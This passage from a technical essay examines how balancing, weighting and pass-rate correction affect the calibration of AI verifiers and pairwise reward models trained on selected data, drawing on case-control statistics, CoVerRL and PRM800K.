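Among attempts that pass the check, the verifier's scores predict 72 too few correct attempts on easy prompts and 72 too many on hard ones. These errors cancel, as do those among attempts that fail the check, so the ECE is zero. Prior correction doesn't change the scores, because half of the attempts are correct in both the training set and the population. If instead 60% of prompts were easy, 20% medium and 20% hard, 66% of attempts would be correct, and prior correction would raise the score after a passed check from 0.75 to 0.85. The new score would be right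 on average, but it would still be the same for easy and hard prompts.

A verifier trained only on medium prompts would probably produce the same scores as the balanced verifier, with the same harm to abstention and compute budgets, but because it has to extrapolate to easy and hard prompts. The balanced verifier is trained on prompts of every difficulty, but difficulty is unrelated to correctness in its data, so training it longer or on more prompts only makes it fit that pattern more closely.

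Balancing removes one distortion. When a builder filters prompts and then trains on the same attempts used for filtering, hard prompts end up with too large a share of successes. One-to-one balancing sets that share to one half for each prompt, and the correct attempts it keeps are still a random sample of the correct attempts at that prompt, so the evidence term is correct.

Balanced test sets are misleading too. On the full population of the running example, the verifier that uses both difficulty and the check has an AUC of 0.942, against 0.80 for the verifier that uses the check alone. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect attempts at each prompt, the first verifier's AUC falls to 0.70 while the second's stays at 0.80, so the test would favour the worse verifier. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) measured a milder version of this bias in medicine in *Weighted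 metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*. They tested a breast cancer risk model on a cohort of 4,377 women and on case-control samples drawn from it. The model's C-index, a relative of the AUC for outcomes that develop over time, was 0.65 in the cohort and 0.61 in unmatched samples. The bias was larger when they matched patients and controls on part of the model's risk estimate. Weighting each woman by the inverse of her selection probability removed the bias in both designs.

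### Pairs and the conditional likelihood

Statisticians usually analyse matched data with *conditional logistic regression*. It starts from a model in which every matched set has its own intercept. For a verifier, let the log-odds that attempt a is correct be α + f(a), where α belongs to the prompt and f(a) depends on the attempt. Take two attempts a and b at one prompt, and suppose we know that exactly one of them is correct. The probability that it is a equals

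$$\frac{p_a(1-p_b)}{p_a(1-p_b)+p_b(1-p_a)} = \frac{e^{\alpha+f(a)}}{e^{\alpha+f(a)}+e^{\alpha+f(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(a)-f(b))}}.$$

The first step divides the numerator and denominator by (1−p_a)(1−p_b), which turns probabilities into odds. In the second step, α cancels. If one attempt passes the check and the other fails it, the odds are 21 to 1 that the passing attempt is the correct one, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

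*Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (Tennenbaum and Kapelner, 2026) traces the idea to Penrose, who in 1934 compared siblings to separate the effect of parental age on Down syndrome from other family influences. McFadden developed it for economic choices in 1973, and Prentice and Breslow adapted it to case-control studies in 1978.

Reward modelling reached the same formula by another route. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, gives each player a score and sets the probability that i beats j to the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe reward models as the case in which a learned function r of the prompt and the response supplies the score. For a correct attempt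 a and an incorrect attempt b, the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

which is the negative logarithm of the conditional likelihood above, with r in place of f. A reward model trained on correct–incorrect pairs from the same prompt is therefore a conditional logistic regression with a neural network inside. Three properties of matched analysis carry over.

First, prompts with only one outcome contribute nothing to training. If both attempts are correct, or both are incorrect, the conditional likelihood equals 1 whatever the scores are. Training on pairs therefore applies the filter from the previous section automatically. Tennenbaum and Kapelner fit a preliminary model to these discarded pairs and use its estimates as a prior for the main analysis. In their simulations, this helped most in small samples. A verifier would most naturally use prompts with only one outcome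 to learn about difficulty, which it can't learn from pairs with one correct and one incorrect attempt.

Second, the data don't determine absolute probabilities. Fang and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry scores are fixed only up to an additive constant, and that a global ranking requires the graph of comparisons to be connected. Pairs from the same prompt never connect one prompt to another, so each prompt has its own free constant. A reward model could add 5 to all its scores on one prompt and subtract 5 on another without changing the loss. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so these constants won't be random, but nothing in the training data makes them right. A score of zero from a pair-trained model therefore has no fixed meaning, whereas a zero from a verifier trained by cross-entropy on balanced data means that the attempt is equally typical of correct and incorrect attempts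 at its prompt.

Third, the incorrect attempts used for training must be a random sample of all the incorrect attempts at the prompt. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2021), in *Identification of causal effects in case-control studies*, prove that with one case and any number of controls per set, the conditional likelihood has its unique maximum at the true coefficients if the model has the right form and the controls are drawn in this way. Pairing each correct attempt with the most convincing incorrect one breaks this condition, and the prompt constants can't correct for it because the distortion differs between attempts at the same prompt.

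The choice of pairs also affects how much weight each prompt gets. A prompt with 8 successes in 16 attempts yields 64 possible success-failure pairs, and one with a single success yields 15. Using every pair therefore gives the most weight to prompts of medium difficulty. Fixing the number of pairs per prompt avoids this.

Training on pairs has an advantage over training on balanced data with ordinary cross-entropy when the verifier is weak. Suppose incorrect attempts are always 200 tokens longer than correct ones at the same prompt, but typical lengths range from 500 tokens on easy prompts to 3,000 on hard ones. A simple classifier with one length coefficient and one intercept would find almost no relation between length and correctness. The pairwise loss compares attempts at the same prompt, so it captures the 200-token difference directly. Epidemiology has the same problem with matched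 data. The guidance in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* states that ignoring individual matching usually biases the odds ratio towards one, meaning no effect. A large verifier that reads the prompt can learn what length to expect, so the problem should affect it less.

Neither loss helps if the model can't let an effect vary between prompts. Sjölander and colleagues show that when the true odds ratio varies between matched sets and the model allows only one, the estimate converges to a weighted average. If a check works better on easy prompts, a verifier that can't represent the difference would learn one averaged effect for all prompts.

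### Correctness pairs and preference pairs

Most published theory about pairwise reward models concerns human preferences, and only part of it applies to correctness. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the Bradley-Terry model of preferences assumes every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. A Gaussian difference would give a different formula. Correctness labels require no assumptions about annotators. If the two outcomes are independent given the prompt and the texts, the logistic form follows from the definition of log-odds and from conditioning on exactly one response being correct.

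The scores also mean different things. An annotator can prefer one of two wrong answers because it is clearer, and this preference enters the loss like any other. The difference between two scores therefore measures how strongly people prefer one response, not the difference in log-odds of correctness. Adding the log-odds of the pass rate to a preference score would not produce a meaningful probability. Probabilities of correctness can always be ordered, but preferences can be cyclic, as in rock–paper–scissors, and Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores reproduces a cycle.

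Sun and colleagues question the habit of pairing only responses to the same prompt. They find nothing in the theory that requires it and prove, under fairly general assumptions, that responses to different prompts differ more in value on average, so annotators label those pairs more accurately. That argument has little force for correctness labels, since a checker judges each attempt separately. But pairs across prompts would help a verifier compare attempts at different prompts. If a builder draws two attempts at random from the whole population and keeps the pair when exactly one is correct, the derivation above still holds, except that the two attempts have different intercepts, which no longer cancel. The model then has to learn that an attempt that fails the check on an easy prompt (0.563) is more likely to be correct than one that passes it on a hard prompt (0.25), an order that training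 on same-prompt pairs doesn't reward. Random pairs across prompts leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset, which prior correction can supply. They also let the verifier use prompt difficulty as a shortcut again, which Shi and Jin wanted to prevent.

### Adding the pass rate back

Since balancing subtracts the log-odds of the pass rate, the repair is to add it again, as for a verifier trained only on medium prompts:

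$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \text{log-odds of the score} + \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where p̂ is an estimate of the prompt's pass rate. Epidemiologists do something similar when they need absolute risks from case-control data. Ten Haaf and Steyerberg (2016), in *Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies*, discuss a lung cancer model from Montreal whose developers used population data for each age and sex group to weight the controls. In studies that follow people over time, *Nested case–control sampling without replacement* likewise describes a conditional analysis for the relative effects and a separate weighted estimate for the baseline risk.

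A pair-trained model needs one more step, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary at each prompt. The builder can score a batch of fresh attempts at the prompt and add a constant c to the scores, chosen so that the resulting probabilities average p̂. Suppose p̂ is 0.1 on a hard prompt, and the model gives 4.04 to attempts that pass the check and 1.00 to those that fail. With c = −5.14, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.016. Since 36% of attempts pass, the average is 0.1, which matches p̂. This works only if the differences between scores are the right size, which may not be true of a reward model tuned only for ranking.

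Finding p̂ is harder. Stored counts of correct attempts cover only the training prompts, but the verifier will mostly score new prompts, which have no labels. The builder can train a second model to predict the pass rate from a prompt's text, using the stored counts as targets. Its training data should include every prompt the policy attempted, even those where the attempts all succeeded or all failed, because keeping only prompts with mixed outcomes inflates low pass rates.

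The verifier can also provide an estimate of the pass rate if the system samples many attempts at each prompt. In the running example, the share of attempts that pass the check is 0.9p + 0.3(1−p), so a share of 0.36 implies a pass rate of 0.1. With 64 attempts at a prompt this hard, the estimate's standard error is 0.1, as large as the pass rate itself. The estimate also depends on the check being equally reliable everywhere.

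Any error in the log-odds of p̂ carries over unchanged to the log-odds of the corrected score. If the estimated pass rate for a hard prompt is 0.2 instead of 0.1, an attempt that passes the check gets a corrected score of 0.43 instead of 0.25. Overestimating the pass rate of a medium prompt by the same 0.1 does less harm, raising the score from 0.75 to 0.82. Counts give the least precise estimates where the correction matters most. With 16 attempts, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.8 at a pass rate of 0.1, by the usual large-sample approximation. For a passed check on a hard prompt, one standard error either way gives a corrected score between 0.13 and 0.43, and 64 attempts narrow the range to between 0.18 and 0.34. If there are no successes, the raw log-odds is minus infinity, and no evidence in the attempt can raise the corrected score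 above zero. A uniform prior, as in *IRDS*, avoids this.

A vague predictor does less damage than a biased one. Suppose the predictor can't distinguish medium prompts from hard ones and gives both their average pass rate, 0.23. After a passed check, the corrected score is 0.48, and 48% of these attempts are correct. The system loses some discrimination but stays calibrated within each group the predictor can distinguish. At the extreme, a predictor that gives every prompt the overall average adds the same constant everywhere, which is prior correction. But a predictor that consistently overestimates pass rates on hard prompts makes every score on them too high.

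### The evidence for balancing

Despite these problems, balancing keeps a verifier from using a prompt's difficulty as a shortcut, which Shi and Jin suspected was happening in verifiers trained on unfiltered data. Balancing also improves stability, and the main evidence for this comes from *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

Their method trains one model as both policy and verifier, without an answer key. The model samples 32 attempts at each question, and the most common final answer serves as the label. The model then judges up to eight attempts that gave this answer. If it rejects most of them, the question is dropped. Otherwise, the model takes an attempt with the rarest answer and judges it the same number of times. It earns a reward for accepting the common answer and for rejecting the rare one, so the two kinds of verdict are balanced for every question that is kept.

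Pan and colleagues argue that this balance amounts to training on preference pairs. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probabilities that the verifier accepts the supposedly correct and the supposedly incorrect attempt, and let ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ be their log-odds. The training method standardizes rewards within each group, as in *SWE-RM*. Written in log-odds, the expected update follows

$$\sigma_+\nabla \ell_+ - \sigma_-\nabla \ell_-,\qquad \sigma_\pm=\sqrt{p_\pm(1-p_\pm)}.$$

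When the two weights are equal, this is a multiple of the gradient of ℓ₊ − ℓ₋, the same difference that appears in the pairwise loss. Anything that shifts both log-odds together then cancels. The weights are equal if the verifier is as good at accepting correct attempts as at rejecting incorrect ones, so the equivalence is approximate and holds only when the weights are nearly equal.

Pan and colleagues see a useful side effect when the two weights differ. If the verifier accepts correct attempts with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so training concentrates on the incorrect attempts, where the verifier is weaker. They call this an automatic curriculum. However, the weight measures the verifier's uncertainty, not its error. A verifier that accepts an incorrect attempt with probability 0.98 is badly wrong, yet the weight is only 0.14. The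 pairwise loss instead gives its largest weights to wrongly ordered pairs.

In one experiment without balancing, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B by combining majority-vote labels with an existing method for teaching a model to check and revise its own answers. The verifier ended up rejecting nearly everything, and final-answer accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They explain that attempts with the majority answer resemble one another while wrong attempts vary widely, so the verifier overfits to the wrong ones. CoVerRL avoided the collapse, but the failed run also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO instead of GRPO), and none of their ablations removes only the balancing, so we can't tell how much of the difference balancing explains.

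CoVerRL produced better verifiers than the untrained models. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on its own answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. The results on AIME 2024 look weaker when compared with a verifier that always gives the same verdict. The figures for constant verdicts in this table are calculated from the first-attempt accuracies that Pan and colleagues report.

| Model | MATH-500: accept everything | MATH-500: trained verifier | AIME 2024: reject everything | AIME 2024: trained verifier |
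|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0% | 81.2% | 90.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 86.5% | 85.4% | 58.8% |

On AIME, all three trained verifiers did worse than rejecting every attempt, as one would expect if they had learned to ignore how rarely the policy succeeds. In the running example, the balanced verifier is right 72% of the time on hard prompts, while rejecting everything would be right 90% of the time. The result may also have other explanations. The verifiers were trained on MATH problems, which are easier, and majority-vote labels are least reliable on hard questions, where the most common answer may be wrong and a rare one right. Adding the log-odds of the pass rate to the scores before turning them into verdicts would help separate these explanations, because it would correct only the missing base rate.

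The missing base rate matters in CoVerRL because the verdict determines whether the model revises its answer, using one threshold for all questions. It doesn't matter for best of N. It also doesn't matter for reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same prompt, provided that the reward is the log-odds itself, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant the attempts share. For these two uses, a builder can balance every prompt or train on pairs without estimating a pass rate.

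## Deciding whether weighting can recover the population

*Weighting* changes how a verifier is trained, whereas prior correction and the correction for each prompt adjust its scores after training. The builder multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its selection probability, so an attempt that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. In the earlier example of a hard prompt with 100 sampled attempts, the builder keeps four of the 10 correct attempts and four of the 90 incorrect ones. Each correct example gets a weight of 10/4 = 2.5, and each incorrect one gets 90/4 = 22.5. The weights then add up to 10 for the correct attempts and 90 for the incorrect ones, as in the original batch. Weighting also works when selection depends on the text of the attempt, in which case no single constant can correct the scores.

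### The conditions

Let S be 1 for a selected attempt and 0 for any other, let ℓ(x, y) be the verifier's loss on an attempt with input x and label y, and let π(x, y) be that attempt's selection probability. Averaged over the target population, the weighted loss is

$$E\left[\frac{S}{\pi(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right] = E\left[\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)}{\pi(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right] = E\left[\ell(x,y)\right].$$

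With enough data, a verifier that minimizes the weighted loss on the selected attempts therefore also minimizes the ordinary loss on the population. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) presents the version of this result that Zadrozny proved, in which selection depends only on the input.

The last step works only if π is the true selection probability given everything that influenced selection, including facts missing from the verifier's input. Suppose a builder keeps half of the incorrect attempts from one policy and a tenth of those from another. Weights based on the average rate would leave the first policy's mistakes overrepresented, and the verifier could learn to give lower scores to attempts in that policy's style.

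Builders can usually estimate π from counts. Lee, Scott and Wild, in *Efficient estimation in multi-phase case-control studies*, analyze studies that select people in several phases. One study of prostate cancer asked all the patients and a sample of healthy men about affected relatives, used the answers to choose whom to question further, and then took blood or tissue samples from a few families. At each phase, the analyst needs the number of cases and controls in each group before and after selection. The phase's selection term for a group is the logarithm of the ratio of the fraction of cases kept to the fraction of controls kept. If a builder keeps half of the correct and a tenth of the incorrect attempts at hard prompts, then sends a quarter of those correct attempts and all of those incorrect ones to experts, the two terms nearly cancel, with a total of log 5 + log(1/4) = 0.22.

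Every attempt in the population must also have some chance of selection, because its weight is the inverse of that chance, which is undefined at zero. The labels must also be correct. Weighting recovers the population of *recorded* labels, so label errors remain, and selection can concentrate them. In the running example, suppose the answer checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts at random. These make up 2% of all attempts labelled incorrect. But if the builder looks for convincing mistakes by selecting attempts at easy prompts that are labelled incorrect but pass the verifier's check, 35% of those attempts are actually correct.

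### What survives without the probabilities

Some population quantities can be estimated from a selected sample without weights. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding, 2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the odds ratio between an exposure and an outcome, given some covariates, to be the same in the sample as in the population. Selection must be independent of either the exposure, given the outcome and covariates, or the outcome, given the exposure and covariates. For a verifier, the exposure could be the result of a check, the outcome correctness, and the covariate the prompt. The condition holds if a builder selects examples using only the prompt and label, or only the prompt and check result. It fails if the builder picks convincing mistakes, because selection then depends on both the label and the check result.

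Selecting data by outcome loses the overall share of cases, and matching also loses the effect of the matching variable. Didelez and colleagues describe a study of hormone therapy and transient cerebral ischemia (a temporary shortage of blood to the brain) that matched patients and controls by age. The study could estimate the odds ratio for hormone use, about 1.9 for former users compared with women who had never used hormones, but not the odds ratio for age. Similarly, balancing successes and failures within each prompt makes it impossible to estimate the effect of prompt difficulty.

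The table applies these rules to the quantities a builder might want. "Kept" means that the selected data are enough.

| Selection depends on | Ranking within a prompt | Odds ratio of a check | Calibrated probabilities | Error rates of a check | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Kept | Kept | Need π₁/π₀ or the population's success rate | Kept | Needs π₁/π₀ or a random labelled sample |
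| Prompt, with no prompt excluded | Kept | Kept at each prompt | Kept if the verifier sees the prompt | Kept at each prompt; the average needs the prompts' selection probabilities | Needs the prompts' selection probabilities |
| Prompt and label | Kept | Kept at each prompt | Need each prompt's counts or pass rate | Kept at each prompt; the average needs the counts | Needs the counts |
| Prompt, with some excluded | Kept at the remaining prompts | Kept at the remaining prompts | Kept at the remaining prompts | Kept at the remaining prompts | Needs new attempts at the excluded prompts |
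| Attempt and label, with known probabilities above zero | Needs weights or a correction for each attempt | Same | Same | Same | Needs weights |
| Attempt and label, with some attempts excluded | Needs new attempts of the excluded kind | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The entries describe an ideal verifier and assume correct labels. If selection also changed the mix of prompts, calculating the averages requires each prompt's selection probability as well as the counts within each prompt.

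The same condition also makes it possible to test whether there is any association, even when the outcome isn't binary. If experts mark proofs from 0 to 7 and the builder selects by mark, the builder can still use the selected proofs to test whether a phrase such as "it is easy to see" is related to the mark, provided the builder ignored the phrase when selecting.

When the condition fails, the size of the error has a simple formula. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, write it as

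$$\text{OR}_{\text{selected}} = \text{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{\pi(\text{correct, pass})\;\pi(\text{incorrect, fail})}{\pi(\text{correct, fail})\;\pi(\text{incorrect, pass})},$$

here with a check as the exposure and correctness as the outcome. The fraction measures the interaction between the two in their effect on selection. If it equals 1, the odds ratio is unbiased even though selection depends on both. This happens when the two influences multiply, for example when one step drops attempts at random by length and a separate step drops them at random by label. Prior correction is then enough.

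If the fraction differs from 1, selection can make a feature look informative when it is unrelated to correctness. Suppose length has nothing to do with correctness, and a builder keeps every attempt except half of the short incorrect ones. The fraction for long attempts is then 0.5, so a verifier learns that the odds of being correct are half as high for long attempts as for short ones.

A builder who no longer has the selection probabilities may still know the direction of the error. If passing the check raised an incorrect attempt's chance of selection by a larger factor than a correct attempt's, the check is at least as informative as it looks in the selected data. Jiang and Ding apply this reasoning to a study of antibiotic use in pregnancy and sudden infant death, where the odds ratio in the selected data was 1.42. If antibiotic use and infant death each made selection more likely and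 did not reinforce each other's effect on selection, the true odds ratio was at least 1.42. A builder can use such a bound to decide whether a feature deserves attention, but not to produce a calibrated score.

### Prompts that never enter

If the builder in the running example drops all hard prompts, 76.7% of the remaining attempts are correct, compared with 50% in the population. Among attempts that pass the check, 91% are correct on the remaining prompts, 75% in the population and 25% on the hard prompts. Weighting can change the balance between easy and medium prompts, but no choice of weights can recover the 25% figure. Without assumptions about the missing 40%, the builder can conclude only that the population's success rate lies between 46% and 86%.

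A run of failed attempts is weak evidence that the policy can't solve a prompt, and so a weak reason to count all its attempts at that prompt as incorrect. At a pass rate of 17%, sixteen attempts all fail about 5% of the time, so zero successes in 16 is compatible with any pass rate up to about 17% at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit is 31% after eight failures and 4.6% after 64. At a pass rate of 17%, 25 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success.

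A verifier can be most useful on such prompts. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) report in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that their verifier regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the policy solved only a few percent of the time. At a pass rate of 3%, a filter that requires at least one success in 16 attempts would drop the problem 61% of the time.

If the builder keeps even a few of these prompts, a verifier that takes the prompt as input and can represent the effect of difficulty doesn't need weights for them. Weights matter for a verifier that can't represent this effect, and for estimating any average over the population.

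### The price of weighting

Large weights make estimates less precise, because a few examples stand in for many. Survey statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. The eight examples from the hard prompt, with weights of 2.5 and 22.5, have an effective sample size of 100²/2,050 = 4.9.

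The loss grows quickly when selection favours convincing mistakes. Of 1,000 fresh attempts in the running example, 500 are correct, 150 are incorrect but pass the check, and 350 are incorrect and fail it. Suppose the builder keeps all of the first two groups but only a share of the third. The check's true odds ratio is 21.

| Share of failing incorrect attempts kept | Examples kept | Odds ratio in the sample | Weight of the thinned group | Effective sample size |
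|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 21 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 825 | 10.5 | 2 | 741 |
| 10% | 685 | 2.1 | 10 | 241 |
| 1% | about 654 | 0.21 | 100 | 28 |
| 0% | 650 | 0 | None exists | Population not recoverable |

At 1%, an unweighted verifier would learn that passing the check is a bad sign. Weights correct this on average, but the correction depends on only three or four examples, so another sample could easily produce a very different verifier.

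Kimura and Hino describe two ways to make weights more stable, both of which add some bias. One raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides by a mixture of the training and target distributions, which limits how large a weight can get. With a power of one half, the weight of 100 becomes 10 and the effective sample size rises from 28 to 469, but the thinned group counts for only a tenth of its true share. For an attempt that fails the check on a medium prompt, an ideal verifier would then give a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.125. If a builder needs calibrated probabilities, avoiding extreme selection probabilities when choosing the data works better than flattening the weights afterwards.

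### Convincing mistakes in PRM800K

The precedent for selecting convincing mistakes is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 human judgments on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They used it to train a process reward model, a verifier that predicts the probability that each step is correct. The model scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities.

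Most of the data was collected in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers sampled N solutions per problem and used their best current verifier to rank those with a wrong final answer by score. They had people label the steps of the top K, then retrained the verifier. They reasoned that a wrong solution with a high score is informative because the verifier must be mistaken about at least one of its steps. In an early phase that used a different procedure and supplied about 5% of the data, 85.1% of solutions were correct, compared with 13.2% in the ten rounds.

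No weights can turn PRM800K into a sample of fresh solutions. A wrong solution ranked K + 1 had no chance of being selected in that round. Correct solutions entered only because the researchers added some by hand or because the automatic grader made mistakes, and the probability of either is unknown. Lightman and colleagues call it problematic to train an outcome verifier, which judges whole solutions, on PRM800K alone. They trained theirs on 100 uniformly sampled solutions per problem and found that adding the PRM800K solutions did not improve it.

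This selection biases step labels less, since even a wrong solution contains many correct steps. In the ten rounds, 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. Some bias remains because a step with an error is more likely to lead to a wrong final answer, so among steps that look equally good, selection over-represents the faulty ones. By the selection formula, an ideal verifier trained on these data would underrate the steps of fresh solutions, and multiplying the probabilities would compound the error.

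The evidence for the method concerns ranking. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained a selector on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. They filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring wrong solutions and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained, right or wrong. On best-of-500 selection, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. They didn't measure calibration, which later uses may need. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes identifying the first faulty step as the first to score below a threshold, usually 0.5, so a verifier that underrates steps would flag correct ones as faulty.

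A small change to the design would have kept correction possible. Instead of keeping only the top K solutions, the builder can give every solution some chance of selection, with higher chances for convincing mistakes, and record those chances. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) did this for advertising data in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*. They kept every click and favored non-clicks that a pilot model had scored as likely clicks, but set a minimum selection probability for the other non-clicks. A moderate minimum gave the best test results at each sampling rate they tried, so including easy examples also helped the ranking.

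### Keeping surprising examples with a known probability

Fithian and Hastie's local case-control sampling selects each attempt with probability equal to the pilot model's error on it, so a builder can favor attempts the pilot predicts poorly and still recover exact probabilities. Suppose the pilot in the running example predicts the true probabilities. On an easy prompt, attempts that pass the check are correct with probability 0.964, so a correct one is selected with probability 0.036 and an incorrect one with probability 0.964. As a result, half of the selected attempts of this kind are correct.

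The same is true for every other combination of difficulty and check result. An ideal verifier trained on the sample would therefore score everything 0.5 and look useless. Adding the pilot's log-odds to the log-odds of the verifier's scores restores every true probability. The sample contains only 18% of the attempts.

A builder can get more precision by keeping more examples. Multiplying all selection probabilities by a constant c, and weighting the examples whose probability would exceed 1, reduces the variance from 2 times that of the full data to 1 + 1/c times. For c = 5, the variance is 20% above that of the full data. Fithian and Hastie also tested the basic method on 350,000 web pages, about 60% of them spam. It kept about a tenth of the pages, and the variance of the coefficients was close to, but somewhat above, the predicted 2 times that of the full data. The predicted factor was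 5 for ordinary case-control sampling with as many pages as the pilot and final sample combined.

The previous verifier is the obvious pilot for training a new one. The method requires a label for every candidate before selection, so it reduces training compute but not annotation, and it suits answers that a program can check. If people have to supply the labels, selection can depend only on what the builder knows before labeling, such as the old verifier's score or the automatic grade of the final answer.

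### When the verifier has the wrong form

If a model could learn a separate probability for every kind of input, weighting and correcting the log-odds would give identical answers. Both methods would divide the counts of correct and incorrect examples of each kind by their selection probabilities. The methods give different answers when the model can fit some kinds of input better only by fitting others worse.

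In the invented oatmeal study, one coefficient has to cover two opposite effects, so its value depends on how much each group influences the fit. In the full population, people with no family history who don't eat oatmeal have a risk of 0.7%. Misjudging their risk has little effect on the fit, so the model fits mainly the people at high risk. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, the same group has a disease rate of 24%. Errors there now affect the fit much more, so the coefficient falls from 1.4 to −0.83. Weighting restores the relative importance of the groups and, in a large sample, brings the coefficient back to 1.4.

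Weighting is still not the better choice in every sample. Fithian and Hastie compared the methods in two simulations, each repeated 1,000 times. In one simulation, the model lacked quadratic terms that were in the true log-odds, and in the other it had the correct form.

| Method | Wrong model: squared bias | Wrong model: variance | Right model: squared bias | Right model: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
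| Prior correction | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Weighting | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Local case-control | 0.0049 | 0.025 | 0.0037 | 0.039 |

With the wrong model, weighting removed most of the bias but nearly quadrupled the variance, so its total error (0.18) was about the same as that of prior correction (0.19). The samples had only about 2,000 examples, and more data would reduce the variance but not the bias of prior correction, so weighting would eventually have the lower total error. With the right model, there was no bias for weighting to remove, and its total error was more than twice that of prior correction. Local case-control sampling did far better than both in each simulation, even though its examples had to include those used for the pilot.

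One way to correct for selection is to add each example's selection term to the model's log-odds during training and leave it out when scoring. Wang and colleagues prove that this correction never gives a larger variance than weighting when the model is correctly specified and one outcome is rare. This is because weighting uses the inverse of the selection probability, while the correction uses only its logarithm. For example, an attempt with a selection probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 or an adjustment of 4.6.

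Another experiment compared the correction with weighting on records of more than 0.3 trillion displayed advertisements, using a three-layer network trained in one pass over the data. The correction gave a higher AUC. The gap was small when non-clicks still outnumbered clicks in the sample, and clearer when so many non-clicks had been discarded that clicks were the majority. This is useful evidence because the model was a neural network, but AUC doesn't show which method gave better probabilities.

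A simple verifier may even benefit from an unrepresentative ratio. Fithian and Hastie point out that logistic regression fits the log-odds most closely near a probability of one half, and that case-control sampling moves this region. In the running example, training at 1:4 moves it to a true probability of 0.8. This suits a system that accepts attempts above 0.8, because the verifier's limited capacity goes to attempts near the threshold. Weighting the data back to the population would return the region to one half. A builder with one fixed threshold might therefore prefer prior correction, while one who needs good probabilities over the whole range has more reason to use weights.

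### Weights in large networks

Large networks raise a different problem, because they can fit their training data so closely that fitting some examples better doesn't require fitting others worse. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weights had no discernible effect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, similar to the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

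Once a network fits an example well, with log-odds of m in favour of the right label, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − log w)), so a weight of 22.5 has the same effect as lowering m by 3.1. That is a large shift if correct and incorrect attempts overlap, because the log-odds then settle at a finite value. If the network separates the two groups perfectly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing m without limit, and the fixed shift of 3.1 eventually becomes negligible.

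Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models on separable data, weights change how fast training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If part of the data is not separable, weights still determine the solution on that part, much like an intercept. The argument from the loss also applies to training with a log-odds adjustment, because the adjustment has almost the same effect as a weight on well-fitted examples.

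A verifier's training data are probably separable for a large enough network, because hardly any two attempts have identical text and the network could memorize each label. Whether it memorizes them depends on how long training lasts. Lightman and colleagues trained their outcome verifiers for one pass through the data and their process verifiers for two. During a single pass, every example is new to the network, so the weighted update still moves it, on average, toward fitting the population.

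Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early phase by training a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order of learning but not the final result. Their weights make classes count equally, while a verifier builder would use weights to restore unequal shares, but the dynamics should be similar.

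Regularization can partly restore the weights' effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters did so, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They object that the effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the selection probabilities. Weights of exactly 1/π would therefore no longer guarantee the right probabilities. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites work in which larger models responded less to weights than smaller ones did, and other work in which changing the form of the loss overcame the problem.

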